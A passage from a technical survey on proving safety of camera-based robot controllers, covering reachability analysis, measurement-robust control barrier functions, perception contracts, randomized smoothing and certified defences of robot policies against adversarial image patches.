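The analysis proved that an aircraft starting anywhere across the runway's width stays on the runway if its initial heading error is fairly small. It also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 m of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. Both guarantees apply only to images the generator can produce.

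Verifiers now handle the combined network easily. In VNN-COMP 2026, nine tools solved all 60 problems about it. The two best tools also solved 20 of 21 problems about larger generators, which produce images of a vehicle ahead at up to 64 by 64 pixels. However, these problems cover only one pass through the network, not the repeated passes of a closed loop.

### Verifying several control steps together

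Cai and colleagues reduced both one-step and multi-step error in the TaxiNet analysis. They reduced one-step error by analysing the generator, controller and equations of motion as one function, which preserves the link between state and command. They reduced multi-step error by combining two control steps into one calculation and rounding the result to whole cells only at the end. The computed region in which the aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells with the older method to 240, but the computing time for all cells rose from 51 hours for single steps to 3,955 hours for pairs of steps.

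Another case study involves a car that must brake before it reaches a stopped vehicle. Its camera images have 32 by 32 pixels, and its state consists of distance and speed, divided into 10,000 cells. With 20 control steps per second, the single-step analysis could not prove any cell safe, even for an almost stationary car 60 m away. Such a car moves less than 2 cm per step, but that can take it into the next cell, and the analysis then counts the whole of that cell, 60 cm wide, as reachable. With this error repeated at every step, the car appears able to reach the obstacle in about five seconds.

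By joining three steps, the researchers proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 others, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided. The researchers then reduced the control rate to five steps per second, so that the car moved further between roundings. This made the controller slightly more dangerous, with simulated crashes from 3,617 cells, but much easier to certify, with 6,035 cells proved safe and only 348 undecided.

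The proofs cover little of the variation that the generator can produce. During training, its four extra inputs came from a standard normal distribution, but the verification limited each one to between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw puts all four within those limits only about four times in a billion, though draws outside them may produce images that look much the same as those covered.

### Geometry in place of a learned generator

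If a scene consists of a few objects that move in known ways, a verifier can calculate the images directly. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) does this for three standard simulated control tasks. In one, Acrobot, a controller swings a pair of linked arms. If the first arm's angle lies between 45 and 50 degrees, the method calculates the darkest and brightest value each pixel can take over that range. It repeats this for the second arm, layers the results, and uses CROWN to propagate the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion.

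The method handled colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, and bounding the image took up to 26 seconds per time step. It produced useful reachable sets for several steps, but then the overestimation grew, especially for the second arm. The researchers calculated where the systems could go but did not report what share of starting states was safe.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from failure to find which starting states are safe. A function l(x) is positive for acceptable states and zero or negative for failures. For an aircraft on a runway 20 m wide, l can be 10 − |p|, the distance to the nearer edge, where p is the aircraft's offset from the centerline in metres. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that the worst possible errors could produce between time t and the end of the period, T. An aircraft 3 m from the edge that could be forced to within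 1 m of it has a value of 1. If errors could push it 1 m off the runway, its value is −1. A starting state is safe if its value is positive.

At the end of the period, V(x, T) = l(x). A computer can then work backwards in small time steps Δt:

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), minₑ V(x + Δt·f(x, π(x + e)), t + Δt) }

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, π is the controller, and e is the error in the state estimate. As Δt shrinks towards zero, this rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, after which the method is named.

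The usual version of the method also searches for the best possible controller and assumes it has access to the true state x. Lin and colleagues instead kept the robot's existing controller and let only the errors vary. They assumed that the state estimate is x + e, with a fixed limit on each component of e, and did not model images.

They applied this to the taxiing aircraft, adding its position along the runway as a third state variable. Calculating V for a 20-second period took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. They proved that the aircraft would stay safe from its starting position if errors stayed within limits that covered 99.68 percent of the errors in a set of simulator images. With limits wide enough to cover 99.7 percent, the worst errors could drive it off the runway. The same controller with other settings remained safe at that level, so the analysis also helped to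 improve the design.

Lin and colleagues also compared their Hamilton-Jacobi method with NNV, a verifier that represents reachable sets as geometric shapes. In a simplified rover test, the region that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs over 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. NNV's region grows partly because NNV fits a new shape around the reachable set at each step. The Hamilton-Jacobi method avoids this source of growth by storing values at fixed grid points.

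The grid limits the number of state variables. With 101 points per variable, three variables need about a million points and six need about a trillion.

| Study and task | Images | State variables | Time span | Computing time | What was proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, taxiing | 8×16, grey | 2 | Unlimited | Not reported | Safe from any position on the runway with a small heading error; no percentage given |
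| Cai and colleagues, taxiing, two steps joined | 8×16, grey | 2 | Settles in 26 s, then unlimited | 3,955 hours | Settles near the centre from every start within 10 m and 10° |
| Cai and colleagues, braking, convolutional network, 10 steps per second | 32×32, grey | 2 | Unlimited | 374 hours | 57.4% of cells safe; crashes simulated from 35.2% |
| Cai and colleagues, braking, transformer | 32×32, colour | 2 | Unlimited | 3,609 hours | 57.1% of cells safe; crashes simulated from 35.2% |
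| Estornell and colleagues, Acrobot | 100×100, colour | 4 | Several steps | 26 s per step for the image | Reachable sets only |
| Lin and colleagues, taxiing | None | 3 | 20 s | Up to 2 s | One starting state safe, with limits covering 99.68% of test errors |
| Lin and colleagues, rover with neural controller | None | 3 | 5 s | About 30 minutes | Map of safe starting states; no percentage given |

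### The camera model and the real camera

The main objection to these proofs is that they are about a model of the camera, not the camera itself. Cai and colleagues accept this, writing that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. They present the method as a form of analysis that goes beyond simulations and tests. On this view, the proof rules out a large class of failures, and other evidence has to show that the model is realistic.

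Katz and colleagues tried to measure how realistic their generator was. For each of their 10,000 training images, they used a verifier to find the most similar image the generator could produce for the same aircraft position. Even the worst match differed mainly by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is good evidence that the generator had learned its training data, but all of it came from one 200-metre stretch of simulated runway. They left other weather and times of day to future work.

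A close match is also not enough for a proof, because a network can react differently to two very similar images. The proof would have to cover every image within some distance of a generated one. The measurements would then show what share of the training images the proof covered. Katz and colleagues suggested adding this variation to the analysis as noise but did not do so.

Estornell and colleagues object that a learned generator may omit images that the real system would see. Their geometric method avoids this, but only if someone can divide the scene into objects and describe how each one moves. They acknowledge that applying it outside a simulator would also require a guarantee that the simulated images match real ones.

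The choice of model also determines which attacks a proof covers. A proof that uses a TaxiNet generator trained on ordinary runway images gives no guarantee against an adversarial patch beside the runway. The Hamilton-Jacobi analysis covers a patch if the resulting error in the state estimate stays within the assumed limit, because it assumes the most harmful sequence of errors, whatever their cause. It therefore needs no model of the camera, but it depends on that limit being correct. For the taxiing aircraft, the limit came from simulator images, and 0.32 percent of the errors in those images exceeded it.

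## Bounding perception error and designing control to tolerate it

Control theorists including Sarah Dean, Benjamin Recht, Aaron Ames, Sayan Mitra and Glen Chou measure how wrong a robot's perception module can be, then design a controller that stays safe under every error up to that size. They use the limit on estimation error to design the controller rather than to check a finished one.

The strongest argument for bounding perception error is that nobody has to define the correct interpretation of an image. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out that perception networks have no specification, so a tester doesn't know what property to test. A bound on the position error can serve as that specification. Engineers can check the bound by running the network at known positions and comparing its estimates with them, even if the network is far too large to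 verify formally.

### Keeping the robot near its training data

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) treats a camera and its learned perception module as a "virtual sensor" that reports the robot's position plus an unknown error. The paper assumes that this error is small near the training data and grows with distance from them. This creates a circular problem, because the robot needs good perception to stay near the data but has good perception only while it stays there.

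Two inequalities describe the circle:

- e ≤ R + S·q
- q ≤ D + G·e

Here e is the largest perception error during a run, and q is the robot's largest distance from the training data. R is the error on the data themselves, and S is the rate at which the error grows with distance. D is how far the robot would stray with perfect perception, and G is how strongly the controller turns perception errors into movement. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

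e ≤ (R + S·D)/(1 − S·G)

as long as S·G is below 1 and the robot stays within the region where S is valid. For example, let R = 0.1 m, S = 0.2, D = 0.5 m and G = 2. The error is then at most 0.33 m, and the robot stays within 1.17 m of its data. If G rises to 4, the error bound triples to 1 m, and at G = 5 there is no bound at all. An engineer can lower G with a controller that reacts less strongly to each estimate, but the robot then follows its path less closely.

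Dean and colleagues also proved that this caution is sometimes unavoidable. For a certain class of systems, if G is at least 1/S, some error function that grows no faster than S makes the robot unstable.

They tested the method on dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA, but modeled the vehicle as a simple point mass. Controllers designed in the usual way drove it away from the training data until perception failed. The robust controllers kept it near that data, whether perception used a neural network trained on about 30,000 images or a mapping method with about 200 reference images.

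### Control barrier functions

The 2019 theory covers only linear systems, where doubling a command doubles its effect. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to nonlinear systems in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*.

An ordinary control barrier function B(x) is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. At every moment, the controller must choose a command u for which

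dB/dt ≥ −αB(x)

where α is a positive constant. B may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero. Even at the fastest permitted rate, B shrinks as B(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, so the set is invariant.

For the robot driving towards a wall, let d be the distance, v the speed and u the deceleration, which can reach 2 m/s². Leaving out the brake delay, the robot needs v²/4 metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is the distance left over:

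B = d − v²/4

The distance shrinks at rate v, while braking reduces the stopping distance at rate vu/2. This gives dB/dt = −v + vu/2. At 2 m/s and with α = 1 per second, the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ 3 − d

The robot may keep its speed until it is 3 m from the wall. If it is still moving at 2 m/s, it must brake at 1 m/s² or more when it is 2 m away, and at the full 2 m/s² when it is 1 m away.

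Now suppose the robot knows only an estimate x̂ that lies within ε of the true state x. For many machines, the rate of change of B has the form a(x) + b(x)u, where a is the part that happens without any command. Let L_a, L_b and L_B be the fastest rates at which a, b and αB can change with the state. Using x̂ in place of x can then make a look too favourable by at most εL_a, the effect of the command by at most εL_b|u|, and αB by at most εL_B. Subtracting all three errors gives the measurement-robust condition:

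a(x̂) + b(x̂)u − ε(L_a + L_b|u| + L_B) ≥ −αB(x̂)

Any command that satisfies the condition with the extra term also satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state. The extra term grows with the size of the command because uncertainty about the state makes the effect of a larger command harder to predict.

If the robot knows its speed exactly and its distance to within 0.3 m, only αB depends on the uncertain quantity. The extra term is then 1 × 0.3, and the condition at 2 m/s becomes

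u ≥ 3.3 − d̂

Full braking now begins by the time the estimated distance falls to 1.3 m, the 1 m stopping distance plus the possible error. However, if the true distance is 1.2 m and the estimate is 0.9 m, the condition requires 2.4 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver. The theorem sets no limit on commands, so an engineer has to check separately that the brakes can deliver them. Here full braking is still safe, because it keeps the true value of B constant.

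Dean and colleagues also used the condition to calculate the largest error at each state that still leaves a safe command. Engineers can then collect more training images near states where this limit is small. In the paper's error model, halving the random part of the error takes four times as many images near a given state.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. When they shifted every tilt reading by 0.2, the vehicle left the safe set under an ordinary barrier controller but stayed inside under the measurement-robust one. The outcome was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the vehicle's position and tilt. But the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 the controller allowed for, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions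 for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) continues research on these functions.

### Perception contracts

A single error limit is wasteful if the perception module is much more accurate in some states than in others. A perception contract lets the limit vary. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M that gives each true state x a set M(x) of allowed estimates. Let R be a set of safe states, and let P(x, w) be the estimate that the real module produces in state x under conditions w, such as fog or low sun. The contract has to meet two requirements:

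- Conformance: P(x, w) is in M(x), for every x in R and all permitted conditions w.
- Correctness: f(x, π(x̂)) is in R, for every x in R and every x̂ in M(x).

As before, π is the policy and f gives the next state. If the robot starts in R, its estimate is in M(x) by conformance, so its next state is in R by correctness. R is therefore invariant. Different teams can check the two conditions because conformance involves only the perception module, and correctness only the controller and the physics. This argument does not establish whether such contracts can join a whole chain of components.

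Suppose the error in the wall robot's distance estimate is at most a tenth of the true distance, and the robot works within 3 m of the wall. A single error limit for all distances would have to be 0.3 m, so the robot would brake when its estimate is 1.5 m, as in the original example. With the contract M(d) = [0.9d, 1.1d], it can wait until its estimate is 1.32 m, because the true distance is then at least 1.2 m.

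### Learning a contract from data

Li and colleagues represent M(x) as a ball around a typical estimate. Their algorithm runs the perception module in many sampled states and conditions, then fits the centre of the ball by ordinary regression. It fits the radius by quantile regression, which finds a curve that lies above a chosen share of the errors, such as 99 percent.

The sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With confidence 1 − δ, the true conformance rate is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) below the rate in n samples. Limiting this gap to one percentage point with 99 percent confidence takes about 23,000 samples. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling. The algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so a separate test set would give stronger evidence. The result is also an average over states and conditions, so conformance could be much lower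 in some kinds of weather.

The contract has to cover every state the robot might reach, and those states depend on the robot's perception. Li and colleagues address this apparent circularity by arguing that a very rough overestimate of the reachable states is enough to start with. The contract can then be used to prove a much tighter result.

If the proof fails, their algorithm narrows the permitted conditions, fits a new contract and tries again. They applied it to a simulated aircraft landing from 2,300 m away and to a simulated drone flying through gates. For both, it found conditions under which the learned contract was enough to prove the system safe. It also found conditions that could make the aircraft's approach unsafe, such as a low sun. The guarantee is useful only if someone can tell whether the current conditions are among the permitted ones.

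### Correcting perception while the robot moves

A moving robot has no access to its true state, so it can't look up M(x). It can instead use the contract in reverse to determine which true states could have produced the current estimate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) learned such a reverse map for a real quadcopter. The quadcopter landed safely with the map, while a baseline without it failed.

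Miao and colleagues added a correction step to a simulated car that uses two neural networks to detect its lane and the vehicle ahead. They trained a third network on 5,000 pairs of estimated and true states. The network produces a set of possible true states for each estimate. The correction step picks the riskiest state in that set, such as the one closest to the vehicle ahead, and the ordinary controller acts as if it were the true one.

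They tested 54 combinations of three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With the true state, all 54 runs were safe. With the uncorrected networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased the average completion time by only 2.8 percent. The researchers chose extreme weather, so these figures do not describe ordinary driving.

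In the 12 remaining runs, the true state was outside the predicted set at some point, so the safety theorem did not apply. On held-out data, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. Success also depended on the controller. In bad weather, the correction rescued all 15 runs with a simple geometric steering controller but only 6 of 15 with a version of pure pursuit, which steers towards a point further along the road. One possible reason is that the two controllers take the car through different states, and the learned sets may be more reliable in some states than in others.

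The theorem also assumes that any action safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This is plausible for braking behind another vehicle, but less so for steering. If the possible states lie on both sides of the lane centre, a correction that suits one side is wrong for the other.

Sun and colleagues, whose model of systematic perception error appeared earlier, instead train the controller and a barrier function together to tolerate the whole set of possible states. If training fails, their algorithm collects more perception data and tries again. If no controller can work because very different states look the same, the algorithm lists the estimates that cause the problem.

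### VISION-SLS: planning the path and the feedback together

Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to colour images of 512 by 512 pixels in *VISION-SLS*. The method starts with DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large image collection. A learned projection reduces its output to a short list of numbers y that should equal Cx, a linear function of the robot's state x. Training also favours projections whose outputs over several steps determine the full state. This helps to keep the information needed for control and discard irrelevant visual details.

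The researchers then measure how much y differs from Cx on calibration data. They fit a polynomial b(x) that is as low as possible while aiming to stay above the measured errors. The fit allows errors above the curve but penalises them.

The last step is to plan the robot's path and its feedback together, with a technique called system level synthesis (SLS). If z is the planned path and v the planned commands, the robot's actual command at step k is

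uₖ = vₖ + Σⱼ Kₖⱼ(yⱼ − Czⱼ)

plus a correction for its starting position. The gains K determine how strongly the robot reacts to each earlier difference between what it observed and what the plan predicted. For every constraint, such as the distance to an obstacle, the optimiser adds up the largest effects that all earlier perception and model errors could have. The planned path must leave at least that much room. The result is a tube around the path that contains every possible run, provided that the error bounds hold.

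Because b(x) depends on the state, VISION-SLS can choose a path along which the robot sees well, whereas most conventional designs plan the path first, as if perception were perfect. In the car experiment, a dark patch hid the middle of a car park from an overhead camera. VISION-SLS planned a path around the patch, while a conventional planner's path went through it and needed a wider tube.

Leeman and colleagues ran each method 750 times on each simulated system. The table shows how often VISION-SLS reached the goal safely and how often each method broke a constraint. The conventional planner assumed perfect perception, and the planner without margins favored areas where perception was good but left no room for error.

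| System | State variables | Sensing | VISION-SLS: success | VISION-SLS: violations | Conventional planner: violations | Planner without margins: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | Overhead camera | 98.53% | 1.6% | 6.53% | 55.87% |
| Quadrotor | 10 | Onboard camera | 100% | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid | 59 | Joint angles and body pose, no camera | 100% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The last column is good evidence that the safety margins matter. The evidence for planning the path and feedback together is weaker, because the conventional planner did just as well on two of the three systems.

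The humanoid backflip task shows that the method can handle many state variables. It provides no evidence about vision, because the researchers left out camera images to test the effect of the number of state variables separately.

The car broke a constraint in 12 of its 750 runs. The proof rules this out when its assumptions hold, so in those runs either an assumption failed or the solver returned a plan that did not fully meet the tightened constraints. The perception bound is an obvious candidate for a failed assumption, because even with 1,500 calibration points it held at only 99 percent of 500 randomly chosen test states. The guarantee also covers only 4.5 seconds, the length of the car's 30-step plan at 0.15 s per step.

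A real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, drove through an office using its onboard camera. It stayed inside the calculated tube and avoided the furniture in all three runs. This shows the method can run on real hardware, but three successes are weak evidence of reliability. A robot that fails in 60 percent of runs would still succeed three times in a row about 6 percent of the time.

### The error bound depends on its data

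Critics can accept every theorem above and still doubt the result, because the proof relies on calibration data that may omit some conditions. If nobody collected images with a low sun, the bound may be far too small at sunset, and someone checking the proof would not find the problem. The bound may also be too small under an adversarial patch that pushes the error past anything in the data. Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is most reliable near its calibration data.

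More data does not fully solve the problem. Dean and colleagues noted in 2019 that a new controller causes distribution shift because it takes the robot to different states than the controller that collected the data. They also noted that a worst-case proof needs the largest possible error, which is much harder to estimate from samples than the average. Even some measures of extreme risk that stop short of the worst case would require billions of samples to guarantee 99.999 percent reliability.

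Supporters can reply that the assumption is at least explicit and easy to update, since engineers have to refit only b(x), not the whole system, in a similar new environment. In the car experiment, a bound fitted to 50 calibration points covered 91.4 percent of test states, and one fitted to 500 covered 99 percent. Neither result guarantees that the bound will hold. One alternative is conformal calibration, which gives a bound that holds with a specified probability. Another is to derive the bound mathematically, but Leeman and colleagues warn that such bounds are often too conservative to be useful.

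### Deriving the bound from geometry

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) derived such a bound in *Perception with Guarantees*. Their method calculates a camera's pose (its position and orientation) from one image of an object whose exact shape is known, such as a road sign or runway marking. It needs no trained network. It uses an event camera, which responds to changes in brightness and picks out edges well. Each pixel of the image is either on or off.

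Before the robot moves, the method divides all possible poses into boxes. For each box, it calculates every pixel the object could turn on from any pose in the box. When a real image arrives, the method discards the boxes that are inconsistent with it, then uses the positions of the object's corners to cut down the remaining boxes. The true pose is provably always in what remains, if the assumptions about the camera, the object and the noise hold.

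The true pose was inside the certified set for all 100 simulated images of a runway and all 138 real images of a sign, but the sets can be large. For the unprocessed real images, they filled an average of 5.54 percent of the space of possible poses. A pose has six dimensions, so if the method narrowed all six equally, each would keep about 62 percent of its original range. Removing noise from the images first reduced the average to 1.17 percent, or about 48 percent of each range.

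Calculating a set took 2 to 3.5 seconds on a laptop processor, during which the wall robot would travel at least 4 m. The researchers expect faster software and graphics processors to reduce this time. They tested the pose estimates but did not use them to steer a robot.

The proof also relies on data, because it assumes that noise never hides the object's edges and that the number of wrong pixels stays below a limit. For the real images, the researchers set that limit at 1 percent of all pixels, based on measurements. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) describes a related method that does use neural networks. Its certified bound adds the largest error on a test set to a margin based on how quickly the networks' outputs can change.

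Geometry removes the need to trust a learned perception module, but only for objects whose shape was measured in advance. The sign must be clearly visible and the only object in the image. If an attacker moves or alters it, the certified set of poses may no longer contain the robot's true pose.

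## Certifying the robot's actions against bounded attacks

A bound fitted to calibration data may not hold under attack, so researchers in certified robustness first fix a threat model. They then prove that no attack within it can change the robot's actions, or its results, by more than a stated amount.

Certification requires proof because defences without one have a poor record. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. Surviving a test shows only that the attacks in the test failed. A proof must cover an attacker who knows the defence and picks the most harmful change available.

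### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing protects a classifier against small deliberate changes to an image by adding much larger random noise. The smoothed classifier runs the original classifier on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label.

Suppose the most common label has probability p₁ and the next most common has probability p₂. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image smaller than R can alter the smoothed label, where

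R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

For example, let pixel values run from 0 to 1 and let σ be 0.5. If 90 percent of the noisy copies get one label and 10 percent get another, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64. The proof works because an attack moves the centre of the noise by δ but does not change its shape. In the worst case, this shift lowers the probability of the correct label from 90 percent to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), which reaches 50 percent when ‖δ‖ is 0.64.

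The theorem holds for any network, including those far too large for a formal verifier. However, estimating the probabilities takes many runs of the network. To certify one photograph from ImageNet, a standard set of images in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds. They accepted a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate was wrong. Their classifiers were correct and certified on 49 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5, and on 12 percent at a radius of 3.

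These radii are far smaller than the change a patch can make. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change all of them by only 0.7 percent of their range. Changing them all by their full range would take a radius of 87.

### Smoothing over camera movement

The noise can be applied to the camera's position or angle instead of the pixels. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, moved a simulated camera at random and took the most common label across the resulting views. The same formula gives a radius in metres or degrees. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, at least 84 percent of the random positions must give the same label to certify every shift of up to 0.1 m.

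Their classifiers of household objects were correct and certified on 81.7 percent of test images for any shift of up to 0.1 m towards or away from the object. One of them was right on 84.2 percent of unshifted images, so requiring the certificate lowered its accuracy only slightly. The formal-verification problems for indoor robot cameras in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) use the same dataset, but with movements as small as a ten-thousandth of that size. However, the smoothing result holds with 99 percent confidence per image rather than with certainty, and the experiments moved the camera along or around only one axis at a time.

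The method also needs a dense three-dimensional scan of the room, from which it computes 1,000 shifted views per image. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) reduces these requirements by adding the random noise to the pixels. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) instead calculates firm bounds on each pixel from the camera's pose and applies them to a runway classifier. The 2026 paper still describes robustness to camera motion as an open problem.

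The three methods above certify how a network interprets an image. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far the robot's commands can move. It compresses the vision network's output to 32 numbers, then trains the rest of the policy so that a small range of those numbers leads to a small range of actions. On a simulated task of putting a bowl in a drawer, this reduced the bound on the change in any movement command from 0.191 to 0.111, in the policy's own units. The bound holds with 99 percent probability for a random camera shift of up to 1 mm along each axis and 1 degree around it, but the guarantee does not cover an attacker who chooses the worst shift.

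### From one decision to a whole episode

A robot makes hundreds of decisions in an episode (one complete attempt at a task), and certifying each one separately is wasteful because some matter less than others. In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move matters much more when the ball is near the paddle than when it is far away. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) therefore certifies the result of the whole episode for policies trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

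The proof for single images does not carry over directly. During an episode, an attacker can watch how the robot responds to one noisy observation before choosing how to alter the next. The attacked observations then no longer follow a normal distribution with a shifted centre, as the original proof requires. Kumar and colleagues proved that a similar bound holds anyway. If a policy with noisy observations succeeds with probability p, then under attack it succeeds with probability at least

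Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

B is the attacker's budget for the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all observations. With p = 0.95 and B = σ, the guaranteed success rate is 74 percent.

A budget for the whole episode does not suit a patch that stays in view, because the changes add up over time. If an attacker can change every observation by 0.1σ, the total ℓ2 change after 100 steps is σ, and the guarantee is again 74 percent. After 400 steps the total is 2σ, and the guarantee falls to 36 percent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates do not scale with the length of a game. Still, in one-round Pong, which takes about 100 steps, and in a pole-balancing task, their guaranteed minimum score was higher than the score of an undefended policy under an actual attack.

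*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) added a search over possible futures. Smoothing gives a list of the actions that an attacker could cause at each step. The search follows every action on the list through a simulator, repeats this at each state it reaches, and returns the lowest total reward it finds. For some policies, this minimum equalled the total reward under an actual attack, so no better bound was possible. However, the search needs a short list of possible actions and an environment without randomness, and the number of branches can grow very quickly.

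### Certifying safety instead of reward

A robot can earn a high reward and still crash, because reward usually combines safety with speed and other goals. In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) also object that earlier certificates treated the observation as the state, although safety depends on the true state. Their algorithm, TASC, checks the vehicles' true positions in a driving simulator.

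The policy has two networks. One estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from an image, and the other chooses an action from those estimates. For a given limit ε on the change to each pixel, TASC works as follows:

1. Use a verifier to find every position estimate that an attacker could cause.
2. Find every action that the second network might choose from those estimates.
3. Simulate each action, produce the next image, and repeat.
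4. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, raise ε and search again.

TASC returns the largest ε for which it found no unsafe state. If step 2 never omits an action that an attacker could cause, this ε is never too large.

The experiments covered three simulated road scenarios over 5, 10 and 15 steps. The search was manageable because an attacker could usually change only a few decisions. At 15 steps, TASC explored less than 0.001 percent of all possible action sequences. Policies without special training received no useful certificate.

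Each certificate applies to one known starting state, and the simulator must correctly predict the result of each action. TASC also needs a finite list of actions and a network that outputs a state estimate, and a VLA for a robot arm provides neither.

### Why CertVLA uses two masks

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies a VLA's actions against patches and altered textures. In its threat model, the attacker can put anything inside one square region of each camera image, up to P pixels on a side, and the region can move between decisions.

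The defence hides parts of the image behind square masks. If the masks are M pixels wide and s pixels apart, at least one mask completely covers any patch of width P ≤ M − s + 1. For example, masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart can hide any patch up to 38 pixels wide. A patch of that width covers about 3 percent of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

Running the policy once with each mask gives at least one action that the patch did not affect, but the defender can't tell which one without knowing where the patch is. CertVLA solves this with a second mask, an idea from PatchCleanser, an earlier defence for image classifiers. It keeps the first mask in place and adds every possible second mask in turn. One of the second masks must hide the patch, wherever the first mask is. If the action with the first mask alone matches every action with a second mask added, it therefore matches an action that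 the attacker could not influence.

Suppose the policy commands a movement of 2 cm with the first mask, and between 1.8 and 2.3 cm with each second mask. One of the second masks hides the patch, so the 2 cm command is within 0.3 cm of a command that the patch did not affect. If the patch had pushed the first command to 10 cm, the second mask that hides the patch would probably have produced a very different command, and the check would have failed. CertVLA then tries another first mask. If none passes, the robot takes the action with the least disagreement found, and the episode loses its certificate.

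### Deciding whether two actions agree

Two image labels either match or don't, but two movements are almost never exactly equal, so CertVLA measures the distance d between two groups of actions. It divides the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers by the largest possible difference, then averages the results.

Some masks change the action more than others even without an attack, for instance because they hide the object. For each pair of masks i and j, Lu and colleagues therefore measure d in clean episodes and record its 95th percentile, Qᵢⱼ. The score for the pair is

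zᵢⱼ = d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ)/Qᵢⱼ

where Aᵢ is the action with the first mask and Aᵢⱼ the action with both. A decision passes if some first mask keeps this score at or below a threshold τ for every second mask. The score for a whole episode is

S = max over decisions (min over first masks (max over second masks zᵢⱼ))

The episode passes if S is at most τ, because even its worst decision then has a first mask that works.

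The researchers set τ using a separate set of clean episodes and conformal prediction, a statistical method that ensures a new clean episode passes with at least a chosen probability. In the main results that probability is only 50 percent, so up to half of clean episodes may go uncertified. Choosing a higher probability would certify more episodes but would mean accepting larger disagreements.

### What the theorem guarantees

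If every decision in an episode passes, each group of actions the robot carried out was within τQᵢⱼ of what the policy would have done with the patch masked out. This is certain even if the attacker adapts to the defence, as long as the altered region stays within the size limit. The theorem covers any content in a region that small, so Lu and colleagues did not need to test the attack with natural-looking patches that *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes.

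The size limit applies to the patch's size in the image, not its physical size. When a camera on the robot's wrist halves its distance to a patch, the patch looks about twice as wide. A printed patch that is within the limit at the start of a task may exceed it by the time the gripper reaches the object.

The theorem also allows a large error in a single command, because d is an average. Suppose the robot carries out eight actions of seven numbers each, 56 in total. A tolerance of 1/56, or about 0.018, would let one number be as wrong as its range permits if the other 55 matched exactly.

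Most importantly, agreement with a masked policy does not make an action right. A mask may hide the cup as well as the patch, and an ordinary VLA sometimes fails even with a full view. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this. Their guarantee of task success needs a further assumption, that every episode whose actions stay within the tolerance succeeds. The guarantee depends mostly on this assumption, which they support with experiments rather than a proof. Even if the assumption holds, the robot could knock something over while completing the task, because the certificate does not limit where the arm goes or what it touches.

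### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The researchers tested four policies on the LIBERO tasks. The table shows how often each defended policy succeeded under attack, and how often it both succeeded and passed every check.

| Policy | Patch: success | Patch: success with certificate | Texture: success | Texture: success with certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned for masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
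| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

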